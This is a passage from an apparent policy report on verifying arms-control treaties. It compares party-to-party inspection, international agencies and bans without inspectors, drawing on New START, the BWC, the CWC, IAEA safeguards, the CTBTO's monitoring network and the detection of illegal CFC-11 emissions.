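He seems to have more or less done so. The State Department estimated in early 2026 that Russia had not significantly exceeded the limits, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*. With no inspections and no Russian notifications, American analysts must have relied mainly on satellites and other intelligence. A few weeks later President Donald Trump called the treaty "grossly violated" (Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*). Both statements can be true if the violation was the refusal of inspections. But confidence in the estimate would have fallen each year, because analysts can count silos from space much more easily than the warheads on a missile.

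New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its predecessor, START I, had also expired before a replacement was ready, in December 2009, and American inspectors lost access to Russian bases for the first time in 15 years. That gap lasted just over a year because the two governments were already negotiating.

This time they have not replaced it. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). In February, the Kremlin said both sides saw the need for early talks but ruled out an informal extension, KSAT's *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start* (2026) reports. In October, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no bilateral dialogue, only occasional meetings on the margins of international events,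 according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). On 19 November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association points out that the three countries have held such a dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, with no tangible results on arms control.

The American government wants China in any new treaty, and China refuses. CBS News reports arsenals of about 4,300 American and 3,700 Russian warheads, while Tandon's report gives an estimate of at least 600 for China. Inspections between the superpowers depended on rough equality, with each side revealing about as much as it learned. China has a much smaller arsenal, and the exact locations of its missiles would be more valuable to the other two countries than theirs would be to China. A three-way treaty might need limited declarations or a neutral inspector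 to be tolerable to China.

When parties inspect each other, inspections tend to stop when relations collapse, which is when both sides most need information. An agency would not have removed that problem, because inspectors cannot work in a country whose government will not let them in. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and again in 2009. Still, a government that expels an agency offends all of its members at once, and the agency keeps its staff and records in case the inspectors can return.

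### Inspection by any party that wants to

Party-on-party inspection can also work with more than two members, as it has in Antarctica. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and forbids military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions there. Any state with a vote at the treaty's meetings may appoint observers. They may enter any station at any time, and the state that runs it has no right to refuse. They may also examine ships and aircraft at the places where these load and unload. The observers' reports go to the other parties, who discuss them when they meet.

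The parties to the Antarctic Treaty ran it for more than forty years without a secretariat. The one they opened in Buenos Aires in 2004 organises meetings and keeps documents but does not carry out inspections.

Governments could accept such broad access because a visitor to an Antarctic research station learns almost nothing about the defence of the country that owns it. The main obstacle to inspection is the cost of getting there. A minority of the states with the right to inspect have carried out most of the inspections, often by sharing a ship or a team, and the others have largely relied on them. No state is required to inspect, so a station may go years without an inspection.

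Antarctica has remained peaceful under the treaty, but it is hard to say how much the inspections contributed. A secret base there would have been expensive and of doubtful military use even without inspections. The treaty's score of 17 in *Trust but Quantify* is not very informative either, because the paper counts mechanisms and the phases of a weapon's life that they cover. A treaty with one very strong right of access therefore scores close to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none.

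### A ban with no inspectors

In the late 1960s, negotiators in Geneva were discussing chemical and biological weapons together. Britain proposed separating them because a ban on biological weapons looked achievable at once, while a chemical ban would need difficult inspections. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and many Western officials thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle. They could accept a ban they had no way to check because they thought a rival would gain little by cheating.

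Parties to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) undertake never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but they do not have to declare their laboratories or admit inspectors. A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state or an ally may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s it hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and other medicines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth and asked for an explanation, but they could not send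 anyone to investigate, and some respected Western scientists found the meat story believable. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

Visits to four Biopreparat laboratories in January 1991 were a small test of whether inspectors would have exposed the programme. They took place after a senior Biopreparat scientist had defected to Britain and told officials what he knew. American and British experts saw fermenters and test chambers that were hard to explain by vaccine research, but their hosts denied everything and the visitors left without proof. A later agreement on reciprocal visits between Russia, Britain and the United States broke down in the mid-1990s, before anyone had seen Russia's military laboratories. These visits suggest that inspectors could have made the deception harder and given other governments better grounds for suspicion. It is less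 clear that they could have produced evidence strong enough for a finding of non-compliance, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon.

In 1986 the parties tried to make up for the missing inspectors by agreeing on *confidence-building measures*, a set of annual reports on high-security laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and related matters. In a typical year fewer than half of the parties sent a report, and the share is still not much above half after some recent improvement. An Implementation Support Unit collects and circulates the reports, but nobody has the job of checking whether they are true. The parties created the unit in 2006 with three staff members and agreed in 2022 to add a fourth.

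From 1995 to 2001 governments negotiated a protocol to the convention that would have required states to declare certain laboratories, provided for routine visits and investigations of suspected violations, and created an organisation to carry them out. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the visits would miss real cheating while exposing biodefence work and drug companies' commercial secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they thought the protocol failed both the transparency and the security requirements. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make a large weapons programme harder to hide. The group worked by consensus, so the negotiations ended without a vote on the text.

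The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, drawing on a list of people and laboratories that governments have put forward. This mechanism covers the use of these weapons but not their secret production. Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet, reported in *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) that Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked the Secretary-General in October 2026 to review the mechanism's rules, whose main principles date from 1990.

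### The attempt to strengthen the convention

In 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to find ways to strengthen it. The group's seven subjects include verification and the convention's institutions, and its mandate covers "possible legally binding measures" (Littlewood and Lentzos, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2024). Most delegates hoped to finish in 2025, but the December session ended without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

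The group made slow progress in 2026. In August its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, told delegates that they had agreed on 90.6% of the text, according to CBW Events' daily reports from Geneva, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates how close the group was to success. Delegates accept each paragraph on the assumption that they will accept the whole report, and if the report fails, they are not bound by any of it. On the first day of the August session, several delegates refused to confirm wording that they had accepted in informal talks, and Meyer asked why they were sending people to those talks.

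He also had to set aside some of the hardest subjects, including economic sanctions and the role of consensus in the new bodies. The American delegation questioned the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the report at earlier sessions. States also disagreed over export controls on biological materials, which some see as a safeguard and others as a barrier to peaceful research, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

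After the August session, the group had five negotiating days left, which it scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. Its report goes to a review conference in 2027. Meyer warned that if this conference merely starts another process, the parties may have to wait for the next conference, in 2032, before they can put anything into effect.

Even a successful report would leave the convention without an inspectorate. The two new bodies furthest along in the text would review scientific developments and help countries with peaceful biology. Several governments say they want more. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called in September for a binding protocol with effective verification, according to Novosti's *LAVROV UPOZORIO*. In December 2025, American officials presented a proposal to use AI in verifying compliance with the convention, CBW Events reports. But a government risks little by calling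 for verification while consensus is out of reach.

Biological weapons became less widespread over the past half-century than many people had feared, and the daily reports from CBW Events give the BWC, which has 189 parties, a major part of the credit. The convention may deserve some, because a universal ban makes it embarrassing to own such weapons and easier for a country's own scientists to refuse to work on them. But many governments also had little use for the weapons, so their restraint may owe less to the convention than it seems.

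### What was different about chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an obvious comparison because it also bans a whole class of weapons and has nearly every country as a member, with 193 parties according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. It has a permanent agency with about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Those inspectors watched the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, which ended in 2023.

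One might conclude that the biological convention failed where the chemical one succeeded because only the chemical one has an agency. However, the two problems differed in several other ways, and most of them made chemical weapons easier to check:

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **What there was to inspect** | Large stockpiles that the owners had declared and meant to destroy | No declared stockpiles when the ban took effect |
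| **Quantity needed** | Usually tonnes | A small sample can grow into a large supply |
| **What inspectors can look for** | Listed chemicals in measurable amounts | Organisms that also have medical and defensive uses |
| **Industry** | Chemical companies helped to design the inspections | Drug companies feared for their secrets |
| **When governments concluded the treaty** | After the Cold War | In the middle of it |

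The chemical industry's attitude mattered a good deal. Its companies badly wanted to keep trading and needed to repair a poor public image, and they took part in trial inspections before the negotiators finished the text. In the 1990s the drug industry had more to lose if visitors saw its production processes, and American companies lobbied against routine visits. The chemical negotiators also had recent proof that chemical weapons were useful, since Iraq had used gas on a large scale against Iran. Many governments therefore believed in 1992 that a country could gain by cheating, while far fewer had believed this about biological weapons in 1972.

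An agency for biological weapons would have started from a harder position on nearly every row of the table. It could still have been useful, but the comparison gives no way to estimate how useful, because nobody has tried a biological inspectorate.

### The effect of the NPT and the effect of the IAEA

There is enough data on nuclear weapons for a statistical estimate. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) asked whether the NPT has made states less likely to seek these weapons. Simply comparing members with non-members would be misleading, for the reason Downs and colleagues gave about treaties in general. States with no interest in a bomb joined early and easily, while India and Pakistan, which wanted one, stayed out. Fuhrmann and Lupu therefore adjusted for how inclined each state was to join, and found that states that had ratified were still less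 likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's adjustments are a serious answer to the suspicion that the NPT only signed up states that would not have sought nuclear weapons anyway, though no adjustment can fully capture what a government privately intends. Their study does not show whether the inspectors are worth their cost, because it measured the combined effect of everything that comes with joining the treaty. A state without nuclear weapons that joins makes a public promise, accepts IAEA safeguards, gains easier access to civilian nuclear technology and gives its rivals some reassurance, all at once.

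To isolate the agency's effect, a researcher would need a group of states that joined the treaty but had no inspectors. The closest examples are North Korea, which joined in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992, and the many small countries that delayed theirs for years. But most of the small countries had nothing to inspect, and North Korea probably delayed because it had something to inspect. Some states outside the treaty, including India and Pakistan, accept IAEA inspectors at some of their plants while building weapons at others. Neither group is similar enough to ordinary members to serve as a control.

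### Conditions that favour each choice

Having the parties inspect each other suits a small number of states that are roughly equal in strength and able to retaliate on their own. It can start quickly. The United States set up an inspection agency for the INF Treaty within weeks of signing it, and its teams were in the Soviet Union about six months later. The parties can also focus on the sites that worry them most. The arrangement works badly if third countries need to believe the findings, or if some parties cannot afford inspectors. A designer who chooses it would do well to plan for disputes between the parties. New START's inspections, notifications and data exchanges were all part of one treaty that either side could suspend. Some of them might have continued under separate agreements with different end dates.

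Delegation is attractive when an existing organisation has people with the right skills and a legal right of entry. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran could use the IAEA because its inspectors already worked in the country and understood the technology. But a treaty's parties then have to accept the organisation as it is, including member states that never joined the treaty, a governing board with its own politics and other tasks that compete for the budget. Where no existing body has the skills, delegation can mean only keeping a list of experts to call on, which is roughly what governments have for investigating alleged biological attacks.

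A new agency makes most sense when there are many parties, the subject needs specialists whom no existing body employs, and governments expect to keep checking for decades. It also helps if the industry concerned sees some benefit in cooperating, since inspectors will need its staff to give them access. The founders can tailor the agency's powers to the task, but they need years to recruit and train inspectors, and the agency can run short of money if a single large member loses interest. States can also combine these arrangements. Argentina and Brazil inspect each other through their joint agency, and the IAEA checks both.

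A ban without any checking is defensible when cheating brings little gain, or when inspectors could not tell a violation from ordinary work. Negotiators sometimes accept such a ban in the hope of adding inspections later. The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk. Once it was in force, every government already had what it wanted from the others and could block any addition that might expose its own laboratories. IAEA safeguards grew stronger long after the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, but only for states that chose to accept the Additional Protocol. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention insisted on inspections from the start. They took about twenty years longer to finish their treaty, and in that time Iraq killed thousands of people with gas.

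## Collecting information

An inspectorate learns most of what it knows about a country from that country's own government. It can add readings from its own sensors, intelligence from other governments, and reports from outsiders such as scientists, campaigners and whistleblowers. All four sources have gaps. A government can leave things out of its declaration, sensors detect only certain signals in certain places, and other governments share intelligence when it suits them. Outsiders can look into whatever they like, but nobody has to answer their questions.

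The usual way to check information from one source is to compare it with information from others. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA sorts its information into three streams: what a state reports about itself, what inspectors collect, and everything else, from news reports to what states report about each other. Analysts review each country's programme roughly once a year. Shipping records, satellite images or dust samples can now contradict a false declaration. Before 1991, the agency was much less likely to catch one because it relied almost entirely on declarations.

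### The programme that Iraq did not declare

Since the early 1970s the IAEA has based its agreements with NPT parties on a model text called INFCIRC/153. Under these agreements, governments declare their nuclear material and plants keep accounts of it. Krawec lists what an inventory must contain, including the type, quantity, location and physical form of the material. Inspectors then work out whether anything is missing:

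**opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for**

A hypothetical plant starts the year with 100 kg of material, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg, so it should end with 105 kg. If inspectors measure 102 kg, they ask about the 3 kg difference, which may turn out to be a measurement error. But this check cannot detect material that never entered the accounts.

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969, and its safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. Inspectors visited Tuwaitha, the main nuclear research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied and found all of it accounted for. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium for weapons, in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites the inspectors had never visited.

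After Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered it in April 1991 to disclose its weapons programmes and admit inspectors anywhere. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections with help from a temporary UN commission. Iraq at first denied having a nuclear weapons programme, but then an Iraqi engineer defected and described huge electromagnets for separating uranium isotopes. Few Western analysts had looked for this method, because the United States had used it in the 1940s and dropped it for consuming too much electricity. Laboratories also found uranium particles from the process on the clothes of hostages whom Iraq had held at Tuwaitha. In late June, inspectors near Falluja photographed trucks driving off with the equipment while Iraqi guards fired shots over their heads. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme within ten days.

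Thousands of people had worked on the programme, although they had not yet produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb. In 1995 Iraq admitted to a second plan, which it had begun after invading Kuwait in August 1990. Its scientists planned to extract the highly enriched uranium from the safeguarded reactor fuel and build one bomb before inspectors noticed the loss, but the war stopped them. Visits every six months were therefore too infrequent to protect even the declared material.

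INFCIRC/153 covers all the nuclear material in a country, so Iraq broke its agreement by hiding some. But routine inspectors could go only to agreed points in declared plants. Governments chose that limit when they drafted the text because countries with large civilian nuclear industries, such as West Germany and Japan, wanted to keep inspectors away from commercial secrets. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had no information that would have justified one.

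Intelligence services had not done much better than the IAEA. On the eve of the 1991 war, the American list of bombing targets included two nuclear sites in Iraq, but inspectors later found more than twenty. The IAEA therefore needed more than the information governments already had.

### Searching for undeclared work

The IAEA expanded how it collected information under powers it already had. In 1992 its Board confirmed that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites and that the agency could use outside information, including intelligence from governments. A year later, the Board looked at American satellite photographs of buildings in North Korea that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste. When companies began selling detailed satellite images, around 2000, the agency could also buy its own. Its analysts can spot a new building or a cooling system in these images, but they cannot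 see what happens under a roof or in a tunnel.

Software also collects information from the open internet. Krawec describes a database that gathers news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, tags them by country and facility, and estimates how relevant they are. Analysts then accept or discard each item, which takes them between five minutes and an hour a day. The database is limited to what people choose to publish.

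Environmental samples are harder for a government to control. An inspector wipes a cotton cloth over equipment or a wall, seals it in a bag and sends it to a laboratory, which measures the isotopes in single particles too small to see. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, most power reactors use fuel with 3–5%, and weapons usually need around 90%. If inspectors find a particle at 60% in a plant that declares only reactor fuel, the plant may have enriched uranium secretly, or the particle may have come from elsewhere. In 2003 inspectors found highly enriched particles in Iran, and much of this uranium later proved to have come from Pakistan on second-hand centrifuge parts.

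The Additional Protocol of 1997 provided the new legal rights that other changes needed. A state that accepts it must report on parts of its nuclear industry that the older agreements largely left out, including research that uses no nuclear material, uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts. It must also report its trade in listed nuclear equipment, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. Inspectors gain wider access to check these reports. The agency can use this information to look for activities missing from a state's declaration. For instance, it might ask why a country without an enrichment plant is buying parts for one.

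Accepting the protocol is voluntary, but it binds a state once it is in force. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 144 states had brought a protocol into force by 30 June 2025, while 47 states with safeguards agreements had not. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) records that Guinea and Somalia did so in 2026, which would bring the total to 146 if nothing else has changed.

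Even after a state accepts the protocol, the IAEA conducts a long evaluation before drawing the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. For 2025, the agency drew this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had both a full safeguards agreement and a protocol. In mid-2025, 13 states with little or no declared nuclear material still had an old exemption from filing even a first inventory. The agency no longer draws any conclusion about these states.

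The IAEA now uses all this information to decide where to concentrate its inspections. Its analysts list the routes by which a country could obtain material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. They class a route of two years or less as near-term and one of five years or more as long-term. Inspectors pay most attention to short routes and sensitive materials. Some governments distrusted this approach because it treats countries differently. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, complained that specialists had quietly redesigned the safeguards system without explaining the changes to member states. The agency has since tried harder to explain changes, and says it discussed the latest revision with 25 Board members before mid-2025.

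Iran shows how much inspectors still depend on a state's consent. It stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021, in response to American sanctions. After the attacks on its nuclear plants in June 2025, inspectors lost access to the damaged sites. IAEA (2026) reported that a year later they still could not verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. The agency had lost what it calls *continuity of knowledge*, the unbroken record of where material is. Satellites can photograph tunnel entrances, but later images cannot establish what was removed during the gap.

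### Intelligence from other governments

A government that discovers a secret plant may hesitate to tell anyone, because publishing a photograph would show rivals how good its satellites are, and quoting a document might help them find the informant. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that an international agency can solve this problem if it can keep secrets. The government passes its evidence to a few officials, inspectors check it on the ground, and the agency publishes its own findings. Other states get a credible finding without learning where the tip came from.

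Carnegie and Carson tested this with new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and with all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that as the agency became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing fits the argument closely, but the fall in suspected facilities is harder to interpret. While the agency was improving its security, it was also introducing environmental sampling and the Additional Protocol, and the end of the Cold War was changing many governments' reasons for wanting a bomb.

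Even if an organisation keeps information secure, states don't have to share it in time. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert. Israel and the United States had known about the building before the attack, but Israel preferred to destroy it. American officials gave the IAEA their evidence that it was a reactor only in April 2008, after Syria had cleared the site. Inspectors found uranium particles there two months later, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

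Sources can also pass on false information. Before the 2003 Iraq war, the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. The agency's staff checked the documents against public records and recognised that they were forged, because they contained errors such as the names of officials who had already left office. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, told the Security Council this on 7 March. The agency could not stop the United States from acting on the same false information, and the invasion began less than two weeks later.

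Even accurate intelligence gives influence to those who supply it, as Carnegie and Carson acknowledge. Only a few governments have good spy satellites, and they will direct inspectors towards their rivals more than their friends. The accused state may also struggle to defend itself. Iran has dismissed documents about its past weapons research as forgeries, and for years the IAEA could not give Iran copies of some of them because the governments that supplied them objected. An agency that appears to work for foreign spies may lose access. Iraq, for example, could point to the CIA's penetration of earlier inspection teams.

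Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both sides but considers it critical to effective verification. That seems right for secret nuclear plants, which few outsiders could find on their own. The case of the Niger documents suggests that the agency should treat intelligence as a reason to investigate and base its findings on evidence it has checked.

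### A network that runs before its treaty is in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has not taken effect, because it needs ratification by 44 named states with nuclear technology. Nine of them have not ratified, including the United States, Russia and China, according to CTBTO (2026). The CTBTO, based in Vienna, is formally only a commission that prepares for the treaty, but its International Monitoring System has been sending data since 2000, and most of the network is complete. The table combines the plan in the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map* with the progress in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

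| Facilities | What they measure | Planned | Certified by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations | Shock waves in the ground | 170 | 155 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | Very low sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 |
| Laboratories | Samples from the radionuclide stations | 16 | 14 |
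| **Total** | | **337** | **307** |

When a country explodes a bomb underground, waves reach the seismic stations at different times, and analysts use the differences to locate the source. They can usually rule out an earthquake, because an explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction while an earthquake slides it along a fault. All states that have signed the treaty receive the time, place, depth and magnitude within hours. A large chemical explosion could produce similar waves, so analysts need radioactive material to prove that a blast was nuclear. This is often xenon gas that has leaked out of the rock, and analysts use wind records to trace it back to its source.

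The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, from 2006 to 2017. The first had a magnitude of about 4.1 and the last about 6.1. Explosive power rises roughly tenfold for every 0.75 of magnitude, so the last bomb was several hundred times as powerful as the first, though the exact figure depends on the rock and the depth. Radioactive evidence was less dependable. A station in Canada detected xenon two weeks after the 2006 test. The network detected none after the 2009 test, and a station in Japan took 55 days to detect any after the February 2013 test. These gaps and delays mattered little because North Korea announced its tests, but a country that denied testing might be able to prolong the dispute for a long time.

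The designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere in the world. A much smaller test, or one muffled in a large cavity, could go undetected. The treaty provides for on-site inspections in doubtful cases, but no party can request one until the treaty is in force.

Each station also needs a country willing to host it. Of the 89 host countries, 50 have signed formal agreements with the CTBTO, and 42 of these are in force. Even China, which has not ratified the treaty, had a new infrasound station certified in 2025. Countries can accept stations fairly easily because tremors and air samples reveal little about their other military secrets, and because signatories can use the data for tsunami warnings. For the same reasons, the CTBTO can give all signatories the raw data, while the IAEA has to keep most of what it collects confidential. The provisional arrangement has lasted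 long enough for some equipment to wear out, and the CTBTO warns that it cannot keep postponing replacements.

### A banned gas in the air

An outsider may be the first to reveal a violation. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's secret nuclear plant. He spent 18 years in prison for it, although Israel had not joined the NPT and so had not violated it. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz before Iran had declared it. Such disclosures depend on one person's courage or a group's political motives, so the designers of an agreement cannot rely on them. Scientists who measure the same thing for decades are a more dependable source of information.

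CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam, and it destroys ozone. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to end almost all production by 2010, and they reported that they had. The treaty has no inspectorate. But the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and an international group of universities had been measuring the gas at remote stations since the 1970s. From these measurements, scientists can estimate how much of it the world emits:

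**emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed in the air**

The atmosphere holds about 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys about 2% of it, or 100,000 tonnes, each year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, factories, old refrigerators and old buildings must have released about 50,000 tonnes that year. Some emissions were normal, but they should have been shrinking.

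Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* in May 2018 that the decline in CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions in 2014–2016 were about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, higher than in 2002–2012. Old foam could not easily explain the increase, so somebody was probably making the gas again. The measurements suggested that the extra emissions came from eastern Asia. Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted to using CFC-11.

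In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol used stations in South Korea and Japan to narrow down the source. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. The team could not locate the rest because large parts of the world had no station close enough.

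China's government inspected factories and tightened its controls, but it reported far less illegal production than the measurements implied. Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the rise. Eastern China accounted for more than half of the fall. Given the timing, exposure probably helped, but it also prompted the government's inspections, and the two effects cannot be separated using the measurements.

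Campaigners and scientists thus did the work that Dai's table assigns to outsiders in environmental treaties. Their task was easier than that of nuclear inspectors in one respect, because CFC-11 spreads around the world and anyone can sample it without entering the country that made it, whereas a centrifuge plant gives off almost nothing that can be detected at a distance. But the problem took years to show up in the stations' measurements, and scientists could use them to trace the emissions to a region but not to a factory. The Montreal Protocol's parties were fortunate that research budgets had kept the stations running, since nobody had built them to catch violators.

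### A checklist for the designer

For each kind of information, a designer has to decide whether the parties must supply it, whether the agency can get it without their consent, and who may see it. The table gives a reasonable starting point.

| Information | Basis | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of sites, materials and key equipment, including plans and exports | Owed by law, with deadlines | The agency; the public sees totals and conclusions |
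| Cameras, seals and samples inside a plant | Owed by law once the agreement is in force | The agency and the state concerned |
| Stations that monitor air, sea or ground | The host's consent; none needed for a state's own stations or on the high seas | All parties, and scientists where possible |
| Satellite images, trade data and publications | No consent needed | The agency's analysts, who can publish much of it |
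| Intelligence from governments | The sender's choice | A few named officials; the accused state sees enough to reply |
| Reports from whistleblowers | No consent needed | A few named officials, who protect the person's identity |

Information that only the government concerned can know belongs in the first two rows. Many governments will not send such information if it is merely requested, as with the annual reports on biological laboratories. Some states volunteer more than the law requires, by sending the IAEA extra trade data or by reporting monthly or quarterly instead of once a year.

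The agreement should explicitly allow the agency to use the information it collects, even when collecting it requires no consent. Otherwise a state under suspicion can argue about whether the evidence is admissible instead of discussing what it shows. The agreement should also require the agency to check information from any outside source before relying on it in a finding.

Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken a set of rules, because governments learn that cheating is more common than they thought and feel more threatened by it. Enforcers who understand this may publicise some violations and keep quiet about others. An agreement's designers can reduce the temptation to withhold findings by deciding in advance which ones must go to all the parties, and by when, while leaving the raw intelligence with the few officials who need it.

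## Inspecting sites and reaching a finding

Inspectors visit a site mainly to find out whether the government's declaration about it is true. They can rarely check everything, so they need to decide how large a discrepancy matters, how soon they must notice it and how many items to look at. Afterwards, the agency's staff judge whether the evidence fits the declaration, and governments usually vote on whether the state has broken its obligations.

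### How much matters, and how soon

The IAEA plans its inspections around the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. Its safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). These amounts allow for losses during manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and some American critics have argued since the 1990s that a skilled designer would need much less. A lower figure would mean more inspections at every plant, and governments have not offered to pay for them.

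Iran's 440 kg of unverified uranium was enriched to up to 60% uranium-235, so it contained up to 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

A *timeliness goal* is the longest the agency wants to take to detect the loss of one significant quantity. It depends roughly on the *conversion time*, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Usual timeliness goal |
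|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The agency can set longer goals for a country where it has drawn the broader conclusion.

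A state that diverted plutonium metal could finish the parts three weeks before inspectors were due to notice the loss. But the conversion times are for a state that has already built its workshops, practised with substitute metals and made every other component. Few states would be so well prepared. Monthly inspections might still deter a well-prepared state from cheating, but they would not give other governments time to prevent it.

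After the attacks on Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025, inspectors missed the one-month goal for verifying highly enriched uranium by a wide margin. At the end of July, the agency reminded Iran of the goal and said that verification was already overdue, according to IAEA (2026).

### From the declaration to the measurements

At a plant that makes reactor fuel, for example, the government sends the agency a description of the building, the equipment and the planned flow of material before any nuclear material arrives. Inspectors compare this description with the actual plant, and return later to look for changes such as an extra pipe. They also agree with the government on where they will measure material.

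Inspectors start by comparing the plant's ledgers with the reports the government has sent to Vienna, and its shipping papers with those of the plants it trades with. An operator who has removed some uranium could hide this by overstating how much the plant shipped or understating how much it received. The false figure should then disagree with the other plant's records, unless both plants are in the same country and collude.

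Inspectors then count the fuel assemblies, cans and drums and check their identification numbers against a list. A can of nuclear material looks the same as a can of sand, so they also weigh some of the items and measure their radiation. For greater accuracy, they send small samples to a laboratory. The glossary lists tricks such as using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another plant for the inspection. Inspectors can make borrowing harder by visiting several plants on the same day.

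Before leaving, inspectors collect the pictures from their cameras and check the seals they attached on earlier visits. If the seal on a container is intact, they don't need to measure its contents again.

### What the accounts cannot show

Counting does not work in a reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. Inspectors there have to rely on the material balance, in which they add receipts to the opening stock and subtract shipments and the closing stock. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to handle. With invented figures for the stocks, the year's balance might be:

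**500 kg + 8,000 kg − 7,900 kg − 540 kg = 60 kg unaccounted for**

The missing 60 kg is enough for seven bombs by the agency's reckoning. But if the measurements have an error of 1%, the balance has an uncertainty of about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the apparent shortfall may be only measurement error.

Inspectors cannot accuse a government every time the figures do not match. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 80 kg, a plant where nothing has been diverted will show a discrepancy above 132 kg about once in twenty years. If inspectors raise the alarm only above that level, someone would have to divert 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities, for the inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

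Drawing up the balance more often makes a large, sudden removal easier to detect. The plant handles about 667 kg in a month, so a 1% error is less than 7 kg. More frequent balances help less against someone who removes a little each month, because the monthly errors also add up. Over a year they come to about 23 kg if they vary at random, but to 80 kg again if they all come from one instrument that always reads 1% too low.

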